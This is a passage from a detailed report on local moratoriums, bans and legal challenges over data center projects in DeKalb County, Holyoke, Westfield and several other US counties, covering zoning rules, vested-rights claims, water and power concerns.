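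Georgia law also made it easy for counties to respond quickly by letting them adopt a moratorium by resolution instead of an ordinance. DeKalb had a particular reason to hurry, because its zoning code did not mention data centers and planning staff had been telling at least one developer that it could build by right.

Douglas and Coweta counties, also in metro Atlanta, adopted pauses before DeKalb did. *Georgia data center boom brings billions — and growing backlash* (Lupiani, 2026) still listed both in August 2026 among the counties with massive projects proposed or under construction, though officials may have approved some of those projects before the pauses.

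### How 100 days became 630

A proposed campus in Ellenwood, a majority-Black community in the south of the county, prompted DeKalb's pause. PCC-DeKalb LLC wanted to build three two-story buildings and an electrical substation on 95 acres. Jackie Malcom, who lives less than a quarter mile from the site, told Capital B that pollution from nearby industry and Atlanta's airport already keeps neighbors with asthma from sitting outside without a mask.

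DeKalb County's December 2025 draft extension of its moratorium covers rezonings, building permits, business licenses and even certificates of occupancy, for both new data centers and expansions of existing ones (DeKalb County, 2025). Like any county moratorium in Georgia, it applies only to unincorporated land.

| Date | The pause | The draft rules |
|---|---|---|
| July 8, 2025 | Adopted for 100 days | Discussion begins |
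| October 2025 | Extended to December 16 | Under review |
| November 20, 2025 | No change | Vote postponed to December 16, 5-1 |
| December 16, 2025 | Extended to June 23, 2026, unanimously | Still not adopted |
| January 27, 2026 | No change | Vote postponed to May 12, unanimously |
| June 9, 2026 | Extended to September 30, 5-2 | Still not adopted |
| June 23, 2026 | No change | Postponed to August 11, 5-2, then rejected unanimously the same day |
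| Later in 2026 | Extended to March 30, 2027 | None adopted |

A November 2025 analysis by DeKalb County (2025) shows that the planning staff had recommended approving a draft in September, before the first 100 days were over. But the county's planning commission and most of its five community councils, which advise on zoning, wanted more time. Two of the councils had recommended rejecting the August version.

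The commissioners then put off the vote. In November, planners wanted another month for minor changes. In January, Commissioner Robert Patrick urged the board to wait until the state legislative session ended, because lawmakers were expected to consider their own data center rules, according to PRISM DeKalb's *DeKalb County delays data-center rules vote until May 12* (2026), a local blog post.

In December 2025, Commissioner Ted Terry had proposed extending the pause by 12 months and using the time for an independent study of the effects on health and the environment. His motion failed 4-3 (AJC, 2025), and the board extended the pause by six months instead. Terry's extension would have ended in December 2026, more than three months before the pause is now due to end. King (2026) reported on October 6 that DeKalb County was considering an environmental impact study.

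Little changed in DeKalb in July 2026. Dukes (2026), in *DeKalb County data center freeze extended*, reported on July 2 that the board had extended the pause to September, but was almost certainly describing the June 9 vote. The planning department published a statement that day on the rejected rules, saying it hoped its work would help future efforts to regulate data centers.

### The rules DeKalb rejected

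The final draft sorted data centers by size. The table shows how it would have treated them in DeKalb County's two industrial zones, according to the county's summary, *Data Center Text Amendment*.

| Class | Size in square feet | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Under 20,000 | None beyond ordinary permits (by right) |
| Medium | 20,000 to 99,999 | Special land use permit |
| Major | 100,000 to 499,999, with a substation | Special land use permit, only on land planned for industry |
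| Campus | Up to 1 million | Special land use permit, only on land planned for industry |

DeKalb calls its special use approval a special land use permit. Data centers would also have had to stay half a mile from major transit stops and use closed-loop or other water-saving cooling. The county would have measured noise in both A-weighted and C-weighted decibels, which would have partly accounted for low-frequency hum. Applicants would have had to submit studies of noise, water, energy and effects on transmission lines.

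The county's summary gives a minimum distance of 500 feet from residential land, but that figure appears to be out of date. WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026) reported that the last draft, dated June 18, had raised the minimum to 750 feet.

At the June 23 meeting, at least a dozen residents opposed the draft and nobody spoke in favor of it. Gina Mangham, an organizer with the DeKalb Citizens Coalition, objected that residents had to comment on a text they hadn't seen. The county had published it less than a week earlier, according to *DeKalb Commission votes against amendment that would regulate data centers* (Williams, 2026). Others said the rules would not protect them, and Mangham wanted no data centers in the county.

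Three commissioners said early in the meeting that they supported adding rules to the code. LaDena Bolton argued that "in order to say no to a data center, we have to define them." The board voted to postpone the decision until August 11, which would have given residents seven more weeks to read the draft. Late that afternoon, Mereda Davis Johnson and Patrick moved to reconsider, and the board rejected the draft unanimously. Davis Johnson said that she and the public wanted it denied, while Patrick gave no reason.

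Mangham's complaint about the lack of time was fair, but the postponement had already addressed it. The draft was also stricter than its critics acknowledged. It limited each campus to disturbing 1 million square feet of land, or about 23 acres. The Ellenwood project had 2 million square feet of space on two floors, so its buildings would have covered about 1 million square feet, not counting roads or the substation. PCC-DeKalb would very likely have had to shrink its plan.

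On August 13 the board rejected the Ellenwood project anyway, as the planning department had recommended. Because PCC-DeKalb needed a special land use permit, the commissioners could stop the project by an ordinary vote, without new rules. But the December 2025 text of the moratorium prohibited the county from granting or denying data center permits while the moratorium lasted. If the later extensions kept that clause, the company could argue that the board had barred itself from deciding.

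### The film studio that became a data center

Bolton's argument applies more directly to a second project, a few miles away. Shadowbox Studios bought about 155 acres of light industrial land in 2021 to build a film studio, but later decided to build a data center instead. In March 2024 it applied to Georgia Power for 651 MW, which at full use would equal the electricity use of about 440,000 average Georgia homes.

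Because the code did not mention data centers, Shadowbox asked the county whether it could build one. Its appeal, attached to DeKalb County's *Planning Department Staff Analysis* (2026), cites three written answers, from June 2023, April 2024 and February 2025. Each time, county officials treated a data center as similar to a communications use, which the zone allowed by right. The last answer was a formal zoning certification letter.

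On July 3, 2025, county staff agreed to meet Shadowbox on July 17 to discuss its application, but the board adopted the moratorium on July 8. Shadowbox accuses the county of deliberately choosing a meeting date after the vote, though two weeks is an ordinary wait for a meeting. The company applied in March 2026, and on June 12 the county told it that staff would not process the application.

Shadowbox claims vested rights under the Georgia Supreme Court's decision in *Barker v. Forsyth County* (1981). A Georgia landowner acquires these rights by spending substantial money in reliance on the existing zoning and on assurances from zoning officials. But in *Brown v. Carson* (2022), the court held that a planning director had not given such an assurance by confirming the permitted lot size, because the landowner could have looked it up.

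Shadowbox has a good answer to *Brown*. Officials had no rule for data centers to look up, so they had to interpret the code.

Shadowbox's spending is harder to assess. The company says it spent $36.7 million after its board dropped the studio in July 2024, including $14.7 million after the third written assurance. Those totals appear in a June 2026 appeal, so they may include money spent after the pause began, when Shadowbox could no longer rely on the old rules. The items it describes as specific to a data center, such as the site plan and the power consultants, cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, and a court would need to see what the rest of the money paid for.

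County staff replied that these communications created no vested rights and that the zoning appeals board was the wrong place to claim them. The board heard the appeal on September 9. Shadowbox probably lost, since 95.5 WSB published *Plans for massive metro Atlanta data center hit another roadblock* (2026) the next morning.

By then, Shadowbox and an affiliated company were suing the county, Capital B reported. This is probably the $30 million case described in WSB-TV's *$30M lawsuit claims DeKalb leaders approved building data center, then issued moratorium* (2026). The companies argue that since the board rejected the rules, the pause has banned data centers "without any rational basis".

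After the June vote, the county's code still does not mention data centers. If the pause ended tomorrow, Shadowbox would have two emails and a letter assuring it that its project is a by-right use. The county could disown that interpretation, but the developer would have a strong case. Until the commissioners adopt a rule, the pause is their main protection against a data center being built without their vote.

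### Extension, rules, a ban or nothing

Other Georgia counties have extended their pauses. Cobb County, northwest of Atlanta, added 180 days in August 2026, according to WSB-TV's *Cobb County commission extends data center moratorium 180 days* (2026). Rockdale County extended its pause to September 8 while it rewrote its development laws. The extension also covered battery storage and some residential projects (FOX 5 Atlanta's *New data center applications paused in Rockdale County*).

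Cherokee County, north of Atlanta, adopted a 30-day pause on July 21 to keep developers from filing before a public hearing on a longer pause. The hearing was scheduled for August 18, according to WSB-TV's *30-day data center moratorium approved by Cherokee County commission* (2026). The commissioners then voted unanimously to more than double the length of the pause. They still had no data center ordinance, according to WSB-TV's *Data center moratorium more than doubled after metro Atlanta commission vote* (2026). This two-step method gives the public a hearing before the longer halt without giving developers the month's warning that Texas law gives them.

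A pause can also lead to a permanent ban, which Marshall County, Indiana, adopted in April 2026. On May 5, commissioners in Bulloch County, in southeast Georgia, extended their pause to the end of the year and voted 5-0 to begin work on a zoning amendment that would ban data centers.

At the September 1 meeting, Commissioner Nick Newkirk put a loudspeaker on the dais and measured 60 decibels from the back of the room, similar to what he had measured near the Colossus 2 data center in the Memphis area. The board still rejected the ban 4-3, with the chairman breaking the tie (Statesboro Herald's *County commission, by 4-3 vote with chair’s tiebreaker, kills proposal for data* (2026)).

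On December 1 the Bulloch County board extended the pause by another six months in a 3-0 vote, with the minimum number of members present, according to Statesboro Herald's *Bulloch commissioners extend data center moratorium another 6 months* (2026). Extending a pause is politically easier than choosing a permanent policy, because commissioners who want a ban and those who want rules can both vote for it.

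If a council does nothing, the pause lapses and developers can apply under the old rules. This happened in Prince George's County in March 2026, when the council's first pause expired before it had passed new rules. A lapse may do little harm where every data center already needs a hearing and a vote, but in DeKalb it could revive the by-right claim.

Councils usually promise that a pause will lead to permanent standards. DeKalb rejected a complete set that was ready to adopt, and Cherokee and Bulloch still had no permanent policy when they last extended their pauses.

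### Long pauses and narrow ones in Maryland

Montgomery County and Anne Arundel County, both in Maryland, chose longer pauses at the start but made them narrower than DeKalb's.

| | DeKalb | Montgomery | Anne Arundel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | July 2025 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
| First term | 100 days | 18 months | 15 months |
| Smallest project covered | No minimum | 25 MW | Not based on the 25 MW threshold |
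| Expansions of existing sites | Paused | Paused if they meet the threshold and lack permits | Exempt |

Under Montgomery's threshold, a developer could still propose a 20 MW project like the mill conversion in Holyoke. The county can use the 18 months to settle its policy on the largest sites, including the plan to prohibit hyperscale data centers in every zone. If the council adopts that plan, a ban on large projects will replace the pause, and smaller ones will go through the ordinary zoning process.

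Anne Arundel's council considered an outright ban but chose a 15-month moratorium instead. Its exemption protects companies that already operate in the county, but people who live near an existing data center may see it grow while the county is still writing its rules.

Fifteen or 18 months should be enough for drafting, since DeKalb's staff had a version they were willing to recommend after about two months. Agreement among elected officials took much longer, and more time did not produce it. A long first term at least spares the council repeated votes on whether to continue, and gives developers an idea of when they might be able to apply. Short terms force officials to explain publicly why the work is unfinished, but in DeKalb this pressure led to more extensions than decisions.

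### What extensions do to a pause's legal footing

DeKalb's first 100 days were easy to defend because the code had a gap, a large project was pending, and staff were already writing rules. Each extension has weakened the county's case, since a court is unlikely to consider only the latest one. In *Tahoe-Sierra*, the US Supreme Court counted both moratoriums together. DeKalb's pause will reach almost 21 months in March 2027, well beyond the one year after which the justices suggested courts should be more skeptical.

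A claim that the pause is a taking would still be difficult to win. If investors expect a return of 8% a year, waiting 630 days reduces the present value of a site by about 12%, slightly more than the 11% for an 18-month pause. Owners who lose a customer or a place in the queue for power could lose much more, but they would have to prove those losses.

The county's reasons are a bigger problem. Until June 2026, DeKalb could point to four drafts and a year of public meetings, but after the vote it had no draft before the board. Georgia judges don't have to follow *Almquist*, the Minnesota decision that requires a prompt study, but Shadowbox is making a similar argument.

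The county can answer that commissioners may reject a draft because they want a better one, and a judge could accept a further pause while staff write it. The independent study would help its case, particularly if the county sets a deadline and uses the results in a fifth draft. The study would be less convincing if the county commissions it shortly before March 30 and then cites it as the reason for another extension.

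## Holyoke, Westfield, Independence, and counties in Nebraska and Iowa

The zoning code in Holyoke, Massachusetts, like DeKalb County's, had no category for data centers. But its definition of a warehouse included "the storage of data and digital information", so a developer could argue that the code already allowed them. The city council removed that ambiguity in June 2026 by permanently banning data centers. The neighboring city of Westfield approved a one-year pause in a final vote on July 6.

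| | Holyoke | Westfield |
|---|---|---|
| Project that residents opposed | 20 MW data center in a vacant paper mill | $4 billion campus that the city approved in 2021 |
| Action | Ban in every zoning district | Moratorium |
| Final council vote | June 16, 9-4 | July 6, unanimous |
| Length | No end date | 365 days |
| Smallest project covered | No minimum | No minimum reported |
| Exemption | An existing academic computing center, up to 12 MW | The approved campus, according to city officials |
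| Position by December 2026 | Ban in force | Pause in force, but the campus has lost its permit extension |

### How Holyoke arrived at a ban

The Shoestring's *Ban! Ban! Ban!* (2026) says councilors first introduced the ban in May, at the meeting where many people learned of the mill project. That date is probably wrong, because The Reminder's *Holyoke bans future data center developments* (2026) dates the proposal to January 20 and reports that the council held public hearings on it in February and April.

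The Shoestring learned from public records that the developer, Chestnut River Power and Infrastructure, had been in touch with the city's electric utility since at least December 2025. The council therefore began work on a ban after the utility had heard of a project but before most residents had. It's unclear whether any councilor knew about those talks in January.

On June 2 the council sent the proposal back to a committee, partly to consider a moratorium instead. The committee rejected a two-year pause by 3-2 on June 11. Councilor Linda Vacon complained that members first saw the wording a couple of hours before the meeting. On June 16 the full council passed the ban with nine of 13 votes, the minimum needed, according to WAMC's *Holyoke City Council approves data center ban* (2026). Mayor Joshua Garcia, who had defended the mill project, signed it.

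Council President Tessa Murphy-Romboletti voted no because she didn't want to ban an industry permanently without a deadline for writing regulations. She also thought a moratorium would be legally safer. The city's lawyers had pointed out that the state attorney general approved another community's pause because it was limited in scope and length. Anne Thalheimer, who sponsored the ban, answered that residents had asked for one and that the council would be "derelict" if it left them without protection.

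Murphy-Romboletti had the better legal argument, because Chestnut River had not bought the mill or applied for permits and so had little basis for claiming vested rights. That may not matter, since Chestnut River told NEPM it had no plans to fight the city.

Her worry about the missing deadline is better founded. She and Meg Magrath-Smith, who voted for the ban, proposed a committee to study data centers and recommend zoning rules by June 30, 2027. Magrath-Smith told WAMC the result might resemble the rules in Mansfield, a Massachusetts town that prohibits large data centers but allows far smaller ones. But if the committee never reports, the ban continues, whereas a moratorium would have required the council to vote again.

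### What the ban means for small and existing data centers

Holyoke's table of permitted uses now has a "no" for data centers in every zone, with an exception for the Massachusetts Green High Performance Computing Center, which several universities have used for research since 2012. According to The Reminder, which describes the ordinance section by section, the 12 MW figure applies only to that center. Athol Daily News' *Holyoke first in state to ban development of AI data centers* (2026) instead reported that the ban covers only data centers over 12 MW, which would let Chestnut River return with a project about half the size.

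The definition covers any building or group of buildings that houses servers and the equipment needed to process data. The council also deleted the reference to data from the definition of a warehouse.

The exemption is tight because the computing center has equipment for up to 15 MW, although a spokesperson told The Shoestring that it uses well below that. Its recent $31 million expansion for AI chips added only half a megawatt, so it can probably keep growing for some time.

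The council seems to have overlooked a third facility. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a defense research center, keeps a supercomputer in two steel containers near the mill, and the ordinance doesn't mention it. A representative of the mayor's office didn't know it was there until a reporter pointed it out on a map. Zoning changes normally don't apply to existing uses, so the supercomputer can probably stay, but the laboratory might have trouble expanding it.

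### What changes when a city owns its utility

Holyoke Gas & Electric belongs to the city, so it could negotiate directly with the developer over who would pay for the data center's power. Chestnut River offered a dedicated agreement to pay the full cost of its electricity.

The 20 MW project was small by national standards, but it would have raised Holyoke's peak electricity demand of about 75 MW by 27%. Garcia said the utility had confirmed that it had enough capacity for the project (The Reminder's *Proposed Holyoke Data Center causes heated debate* (2026)). Benjamin Marshall, the company's co-managing director, told The Shoestring that a substation near the mill had 25 MW to spare because the utility had built it for growth that didn't happen.

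If Marshall was right, the mill could have shared the cost of equipment that customers were already paying for, and their bills might have fallen slightly. His claim that the site would run on Holyoke's "own clean hydroelectricity" is weaker. The utility's hydroelectric plant has no surplus, so the city would probably have had to buy more power from the regional market.

Residents' other objections included noise and air pollution in neighborhoods that are already next to industry and have high asthma rates. The company's early estimate of 250,000 gallons of water a day is about what cooling towers would need at a site this size. Marshall said the city's water system could supply much more than that. Councilor Michael Sullivan was booed loudly for saying the project wouldn't affect the water supply at all.

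The city gave up an expected $2 million or more a year in property tax by turning the project down. The existing computing center, a nonprofit, pays about $90,000 a year in place of taxes.

Independence, Missouri, near Kansas City, also owns its electric utility. The city's July 2026 moratorium lasts 180 days, about half as long as Westfield's, so it will expire between late December and late January unless the council extends it. As in DeKalb, the council may take longer to agree on new rules than to draft them.

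### Westfield's pause and the campus it left out

Westfield's planning board recommended a moratorium on June 16, the day of Holyoke's ban. The council voted unanimously on June 18, in front of about 100 residents, and again on July 6. Kristen Mello, the councilor who led the effort, wanted time to work with university researchers on where the city could allow data centers without harming drinking water, air or public health.

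Officials said the moratorium did not cover the only data center project before the city. Servistar Realties proposed the $2.7 billion campus on 155 acres in 2021, and expected to pay the city an average of $11 million a year once it was complete (The Westfield News' *Public hearing Thursday for $2.7B data center project*). The planning board approved it unanimously that October, after questions about diesel generators and fire systems close to the city's aquifer. The plan was for ten buildings. Its figure of 18 to 42 MW is probably for each building, which would make 180 to 420 MW in total.

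The developers then stopped communicating. The Shoestring (2025) found in city records that the post office had returned the city's mailed copy of the permit as "refused", and that the project appeared to be abandoned by late 2025. The state administratively dissolved the company that year. Erik Bartone, one of its members, called this a minor technicality.

At the June 18 meeting, Paul Corey, another Servistar partner, asked whether the moratorium applied to his project. The council president, John Beltrandi, declined to answer and also stopped residents from discussing the project. City officials said elsewhere that the project was exempt because the city had already approved it.

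Westfield also has its own utility, Westfield Gas and Electric, but the campus was too big for the local network. Servistar told the mayor that the campus would connect separately and have "no negative impact" on other customers. The utility's general manager, Tom Flaherty, said the regional grid operator, ISO New England, would first have to study the connection. The utility would then build a substation at Servistar's expense to step down power from nearby high-voltage lines. Flaherty expected this to take about five years, much longer than the moratorium.

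### The permit that ran out

An existing permit deadline limited Servistar's project in a way the moratorium could not. Under the City of Westfield zoning ordinance, a special permit lapses if construction has not begun within three years, unless the board that granted it finds good cause for an exception. Servistar received its permit in October 2021, and a state extension during the COVID-19 pandemic added two years, so the company had until October 2026 to begin construction.

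Servistar asked for three more years. On September 15, about a hundred construction workers rallied for the project and about a dozen residents came to oppose it, according to *As Westfield data center permit vote looms* (Paleologopoulos, 2026). An electricians' union had argued since June that the campus would bring work and tax revenue. Most speakers at the summer meetings were opponents. The rally showed that the project also had supporters, though neither crowd necessarily represented the city.

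In mid-October the Westfield Planning Board unanimously refused to extend the special permit for the Servistar data center, for lack of good cause (Porter, 2026, *Westfield Planning Board denies special permit extension for Servistar data center*). Michael Roeder, a resident, had made much of the case against an extension in July, when he told the council that Servistar had not accepted its permits, bought the land or formally applied to ISO New England.

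The long wait for power does little to excuse Servistar for not building, because the company had not begun the process of obtaining power. Even with an extension to October 2029, it would probably have had no grid power until 2031 or later.

Bishop (2026), in *Westfield Planning Board denies permit extension for hyperscale data center project*, reported that the campus could not proceed without the extension. Servistar appealed the denial in Land Court on November 4, in a complaint that names the members of the planning board (Porter, 2026, *Servistar files Land Court appeal of denial of permit extension*).

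The moratorium could now affect Servistar. The city exempted the company's project because it already had a permit, but if Servistar loses in court, it will need a new one. A new application would probably have to wait until the moratorium ends in July 2027 and then meet whatever rules the council has adopted. Something similar happened to the Landover campus in Maryland, which escaped a moratorium until the county changed another law.

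### Farm counties, and pauses that cover more than data centers

In much of Nebraska and Iowa, a data center would be built on land zoned for farming. A county can protect this farmland directly by refusing or delaying the change of use, but it has less control over groundwater and transmission lines.

Many Nebraska farms irrigate from wells, so a data center that pumps from the same aquifer could compete with them for water. But the state's natural resources districts, elected bodies separate from the counties, regulate groundwater. Publicly owned utilities supply Nebraska's electricity, so rural voters have some say in what a large new customer pays.

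High-voltage lines are harder for a county to stop than data centers. In Iowa, a state commission approves most such lines outside cities and can let a utility take an easement over a farm if the owner refuses to sell one. A county moratorium can keep a data center off a field, but it can't stop a line from crossing the county to reach a data center elsewhere.

Some Iowa counties have paused data centers together with solar farms, wind turbines or battery storage. These projects have little in common technically, but all of them can put industrial equipment on farmland and require new power lines, and an older rural zoning code may have no rules for any of them. A small planning office can save time by studying them together. The city of Hillsboro, Oregon, also paused data centers and battery storage in one vote.

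In February 2026, months before Westfield's data center vote, the city's planning board held a hearing on a separate moratorium for battery storage. The city planner, Jay Vinskey, explained that the city had no battery rules and needed time to write them, and that the state would still control large facilities (City of Westfield's *Planning Board Minutes* (2026)).

Separate pauses take more meetings, but each can end as soon as its own rules are ready. In a combined pause, a dispute over data centers can delay a solar farm that nobody opposes. A combined pause can also work against residents who worry about electricity bills, because it delays solar, wind and battery projects that would add supply while data centers add demand. A county that has to defend a combined pause in court will need findings for each type of project, because noise from cooling fans doesn't justify stopping a solar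 farm.

### Acting before a developer arrives

Several of Holyoke's and Westfield's neighbors adopted restrictions too. Northampton residents feared that a data center might replace a Coca-Cola plant that was about to close (Cammalleri (2026), in *As Coca-Cola plant closes, Northampton weighs rules for AI data centers*). The city council formed a study committee in October and unanimously adopted a one-year moratorium on November 5. By then Greenfield and Easthampton also had moratoriums, and the town of Shutesbury had a ban (Cammalleri (2026), in *Northampton City Council unanimously approves yearlong moratorium on AI data centers*).

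Agawam moved toward a 270-day pause, with an optional 90-day extension, although officials there knew of no interested developer. The Reminder's *Agawam moves toward 270 day moratorium on data centers* reported one explanation, that developers look for places that own their water and electric utilities. Holyoke and Westfield, which each own an electric utility, both attracted a project.

Acting early is legally easier because nobody yet has a permit, a pending application or much reason to sue. A city also gives up little if no developer was likely to come. *Bracing for the data center boom* (Klein, 2026) notes that land in Massachusetts is expensive and that commercial electricity there costs 24 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 15 cents nationally. At those average rates, a site drawing a constant 20 MW would pay nearly $16 million a year more in Massachusetts than at the national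 average. A large customer could negotiate a better price, but the gap suggests that many of the state's early pauses are blocking few projects.

A council that acts early has to guess at a project's demands and benefits. Holyoke's councilors could weigh a specific amount of power, water and tax revenue, while Northampton's debated whether to include limits on electricity use without a project to measure them against. But Northampton set up its study committee before it voted, while Holyoke was still trying to create one after its ban passed.

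Once a developer has a project in mind, whether a local government can stop it depends mostly on how far the project has progressed. Holyoke could stop the mill conversion with one vote because the company had not applied for anything. Westfield was five years too late to do the same with a moratorium, and its planning board got another chance only because Servistar had not started building.

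## Moratoriums challenged in court or declared invalid

Some developers challenged the moratoriums themselves. By early December 2026, a California judge had set one aside, and counties in Texas and Illinois had dropped theirs without a court ruling. The developer in Holyoke chose not to fight the city's ban, and Servistar sued over its expired permit rather than Westfield's moratorium.

| Legal attack | Place | Argument | Position in early December 2026 |
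|---|---|---|---|
| No authority | Hill County, Texas | Texas counties generally have no zoning power | Repealed in June; suit settled |
| Faulty procedure | Logan County, Illinois | The board skipped an advisory vote and hearings | County's lawyer declared it invalid in June; no ruling |
| Vested rights | Chatham County, North Carolina | The county had confirmed that the project was allowed by right | Suit filed in April; apparently no ruling |
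| Inadequate findings | Imperial County, California | The county identified no immediate threat | Judge set it aside in August; board voted for a new freeze in October |

A county that skipped a hearing or wrote weak findings can hold the hearing or rewrite the findings, then adopt the moratorium again. A county without zoning power has to wait for the state legislature to grant it. Vested rights usually protect only the developer who holds them, so a county can lose a vested rights claim and still enforce its moratorium against other developers.

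### How Logan County lost its moratorium

On May 19, 2026, the board of Logan County, in central Illinois, voted 6-4 to stop processing data center applications for 12 months. Hut 8, a publicly traded Miami company, wanted to build a 500 MW, $5 billion data center on farmland near Latham, a village of 350 people. The company promised $65 million a year in new local revenue. Board member Dale Nelson hoped the project would also bring 200 full-time jobs to the county, which was about to lose a prison with more than 400 employees. But Illinois Times reported that opponents vastly outnumbered supporters at months of meetings.

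Bradley Hauge, the state's attorney (the county's prosecutor and legal adviser), told board members on June 18 that the pause was not binding, though no court ruled on it. He said the proposal should first have gone to the county's zoning board of appeals for an advisory vote, and then to public hearings. Nelson said Hut 8 had made a similar argument in an email two days earlier and threatened legal action.

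Hauge's position was not entirely consistent. The board had adopted a 60-day pause in February, also without an advisory vote, and he did not declare it invalid at the time. His opinion would not bind a judge, but it had much the same effect for Hut 8 as a court order, because the county's zoning office followed it, accepted the company's applications and declared them complete on June 29.

Later on June 18, the board voted on a zoning ordinance that would have set standards for data centers. Nelson hoped Hauge's advice would persuade his colleagues to pass it, but it failed 5-6. This left the county with neither a moratorium nor data center rules, although Hut 8 still needed the board to approve a rezoning or a conditional use.

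Hut 8 also looked for a way around the county board. If Latham annexed the site, the village would control the zoning, according to Olsen's *End run for data center developer* (2026). The company offered Latham $8 million to $11 million a year for 15 years, or 27 to 38 times the village's annual revenue. Village President Theodore Allen supported the plan, but he informally polled the trustees and found that it would fail, according to Illinois Times' *Future uncertain for Logan County data center* (2026). Trustee Ryan Virden said residents' concerns about noise and light had confirmed his opposition, despite what the money could do for the village.

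Hauge then found technical mistakes in Hut 8's county applications, and officials took the applications off the August agendas. Hut 8 disagreed with him but could correct and resubmit them. In early November the data center was still only a proposal, according to Crawford (2026) in *Statewide*.

### Champaign County and the Mahomet Aquifer

Champaign County, also in central Illinois, adopted a 12-month pause on April 23 by a vote of 11-3. It handled the pause as a zoning case, according to *Illinois Moratoria*, an online inventory, so it probably took the step that Logan County skipped. The pause covers data centers with at least 10,000 square feet of processing area. IPM Newsroom's *Champaign County Board approves 1-year data center moratorium* reported that board member Emily Rodriguez had argued against a nine-month version because staff lacked the capacity to finish the rules that quickly.

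The county's reasons include protecting the Mahomet Aquifer, a layer of sand and gravel in a buried river valley under east-central Illinois. About half a million people get their drinking water from it, including residents of Champaign and Urbana.

Two rumored projects, one on about 300 acres near southwest Champaign and the other on 313 acres in Mahomet, raised the fear that data centers would deplete it. CU-CitizenAccess (2026), a local news site, reported that nobody had said which companies were behind the projects or exactly where they would go. More than a hundred residents came to support the pause.

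No one can calculate the sites' effect on the aquifer without knowing how much power they would draw and how they would be cooled. Cooling towers would use about ten times as much water over a year as dry coolers with some evaporation. Hut 8 says its Logan County site would constantly recycle water hauled in from elsewhere. If the site also evaporated no water, neighbors would have little reason to worry about the amount of water in their wells.

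Heavy pumping lowers the water level most around the largest wells, so nearby shallow wells can run short long before the aquifer is empty. Thick clay covers much of the Mahomet Aquifer, so rain refills it slowly. John Marlin, an Urbana resident, told county officials that much of the local recharge comes from the Sangamon River and that rivers had been extremely low that year (IPM Newsroom's *Champaign County takes first step towards a one-year data center moratorium*). Hydrologists agree that the river feeds the aquifer in places, so a drought is a bad time to add a large user.

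Illinois law generally lets landowners take groundwater for any reasonable use. A company planning a very large well must notify the local soil and water conservation district but usually does not need a state permit for the amount it pumps. The aquifer's special protections mostly concern contamination. The US Environmental Protection Agency designated part of it a sole source of drinking water in 2015, and Illinois banned carbon dioxide storage there in 2025.

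Champaign County is therefore trying to protect its water through zoning. A task force is drafting the rules, and one of its members is Andrew Rehn of Prairie Rivers Network (2026), an environmental group that wants to keep large users from draining the aquifer. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB4206* (2026), introduced in May, would expressly let counties set data center standards, including limits on how many can locate in one area. But each county would decide whether to set them, so a neighboring county could still approve a data center over the same aquifer.

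### Chatham County and the vested-rights argument

Chatham County, North Carolina, west of Raleigh, adopted a 12-month moratorium on February 11, 2026. Eco TIP West, a land development company, sued on April 23 because the moratorium blocks a planned data center of about 750 MW that would include cryptocurrency mining. The site is part of an industrial area that the county had spent years marketing to large employers.

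Eco TIP West's *Complaint* (2026) builds its case for vested rights in five steps:

1. The county's code allows "data processing, hosting and related services" by right on heavy industrial land with public water and sewer.
2. The county confirmed this for the site in writing. On October 29, 2025, planning staff issued a "zoning interpretation", and the next day the planning director, Jason Sullivan, added a letter accepting that water and sewer were available.
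3. Under state law, those documents are a development permit, which gives its holder vested rights. Nobody appealed within 30 days, so the decision is final.
4. The company also spent more than $11 million in good faith, relying on this and earlier county and state approvals.
5. North Carolina's moratorium law exempts projects with this kind of protection, so the county must let the data center continue.

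The first two steps look solid because the company quotes the county's own letters. The third is much more open to dispute because staff had answered a question about which uses the zone allows but had not approved a building or layout. A judge might decide that such an answer is not a permit.

If so, the company's case would depend on its spending. It says it began spending in 2022, but the county did not issue the interpretation until October 2025, so the company can't have relied on it for any spending before then. Eco TIP West answers that it already had other permits and that the land has been zoned for heavy industry since 1969. A court would have to examine what those permits covered and decide how much of the $11 million went toward a data center, because clearing land and preparing an industrial site could also serve a factory.

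The company has another argument that does not depend on spending. North Carolina's "permit choice" law can let a developer keep the rules that were in force when it applied. Eco TIP West's lawyer, Patrick Bradshaw, told the commissioners that a site plan application was pending.

In January, County Manager Bryan Thompson told the commissioners that there were no active applications or projects the pause could affect. The company alleges that this was wrong because Thompson had known about its plans since October. It also alleges that commissioners agreed on the pause in private and kept the company from finding out, and that the county attorney's office later denied its request for an exemption without giving reasons.

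Both accounts of "no active applications" could be partly true. Mark Ashness, an engineer for the project, told the February hearing that the company had made a "pre-submittal" after meeting county inspectors and the fire marshal. If that was only a preliminary filing, Thompson may have been technically right even though he knew a project was coming, and the permit-choice argument would be weaker.

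Eco TIP West also wants the court to strike down the whole moratorium. State law requires the county to explain which alternatives it considered and why they were inadequate, but the ordinance says only that officials looked for alternatives and "found none". It also halts "development regulations" where the statute refers to "development approvals", though this looks like a drafting slip that a judge could forgive. The missing explanation is harder to excuse, because one obvious alternative was to require a special use permit for new data centers and exempt any project with vested rights.

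County planner Hunter Glenn defended the length of the pause by estimating four months to study data centers and six to eight months to change the zoning code. The company says the county could change the code in under 90 days. DeKalb's experience suggests both estimates may be too short if the commissioners can't agree.

The new rules could matter more to Eco TIP West than the delay. The 12-month pause is due to end in February 2027, and Duke Energy, the local utility, expects to have power for the project between 2028 and 2030. Eco TIP West argues that removing data centers from the list of uses allowed by right would be an illegal "down-zoning", a change that reduces what owners can do with their land. If a court agreed, the county would have trouble applying stricter permanent rules to the site, even if the moratorium was valid.

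### Imperial County and the missing threat

Imperial County, in California's southeastern corner, lost because of what it wrote in its ordinances. Sebastian Rucci, a developer and lawyer, wanted to build a data center of nearly 1 million square feet there. It could use about 750,000 gallons of water a day and more electricity than the whole county used in 2024, according to KPBS's *After months of public pressure, Imperial County passes temporary moratorium* (2026).

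In April, four of the five county supervisors approved merging several lots for the project. On June 16, all five voted for a 45-day freeze on data center approvals, and in July they extended it to a year. The nonprofit newsroom inewsource (2026) reported that under the longer freeze, staff could process applications but not approve them.

Rucci sued on behalf of his company, Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing. California lets a county adopt an urgency ordinance without the usual zoning procedure, but only if its supervisors find that there is a "current and immediate threat" to the public and that approving the permits would result in that threat. At the July 28 hearing, Rucci told Judge Jeffrey Jones that there was "no harm identified", according to Western Water's *Data center water fight heads to Imperial County court* (2026). Jones pressed the county's attorney, Nathan George, on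 the same point.

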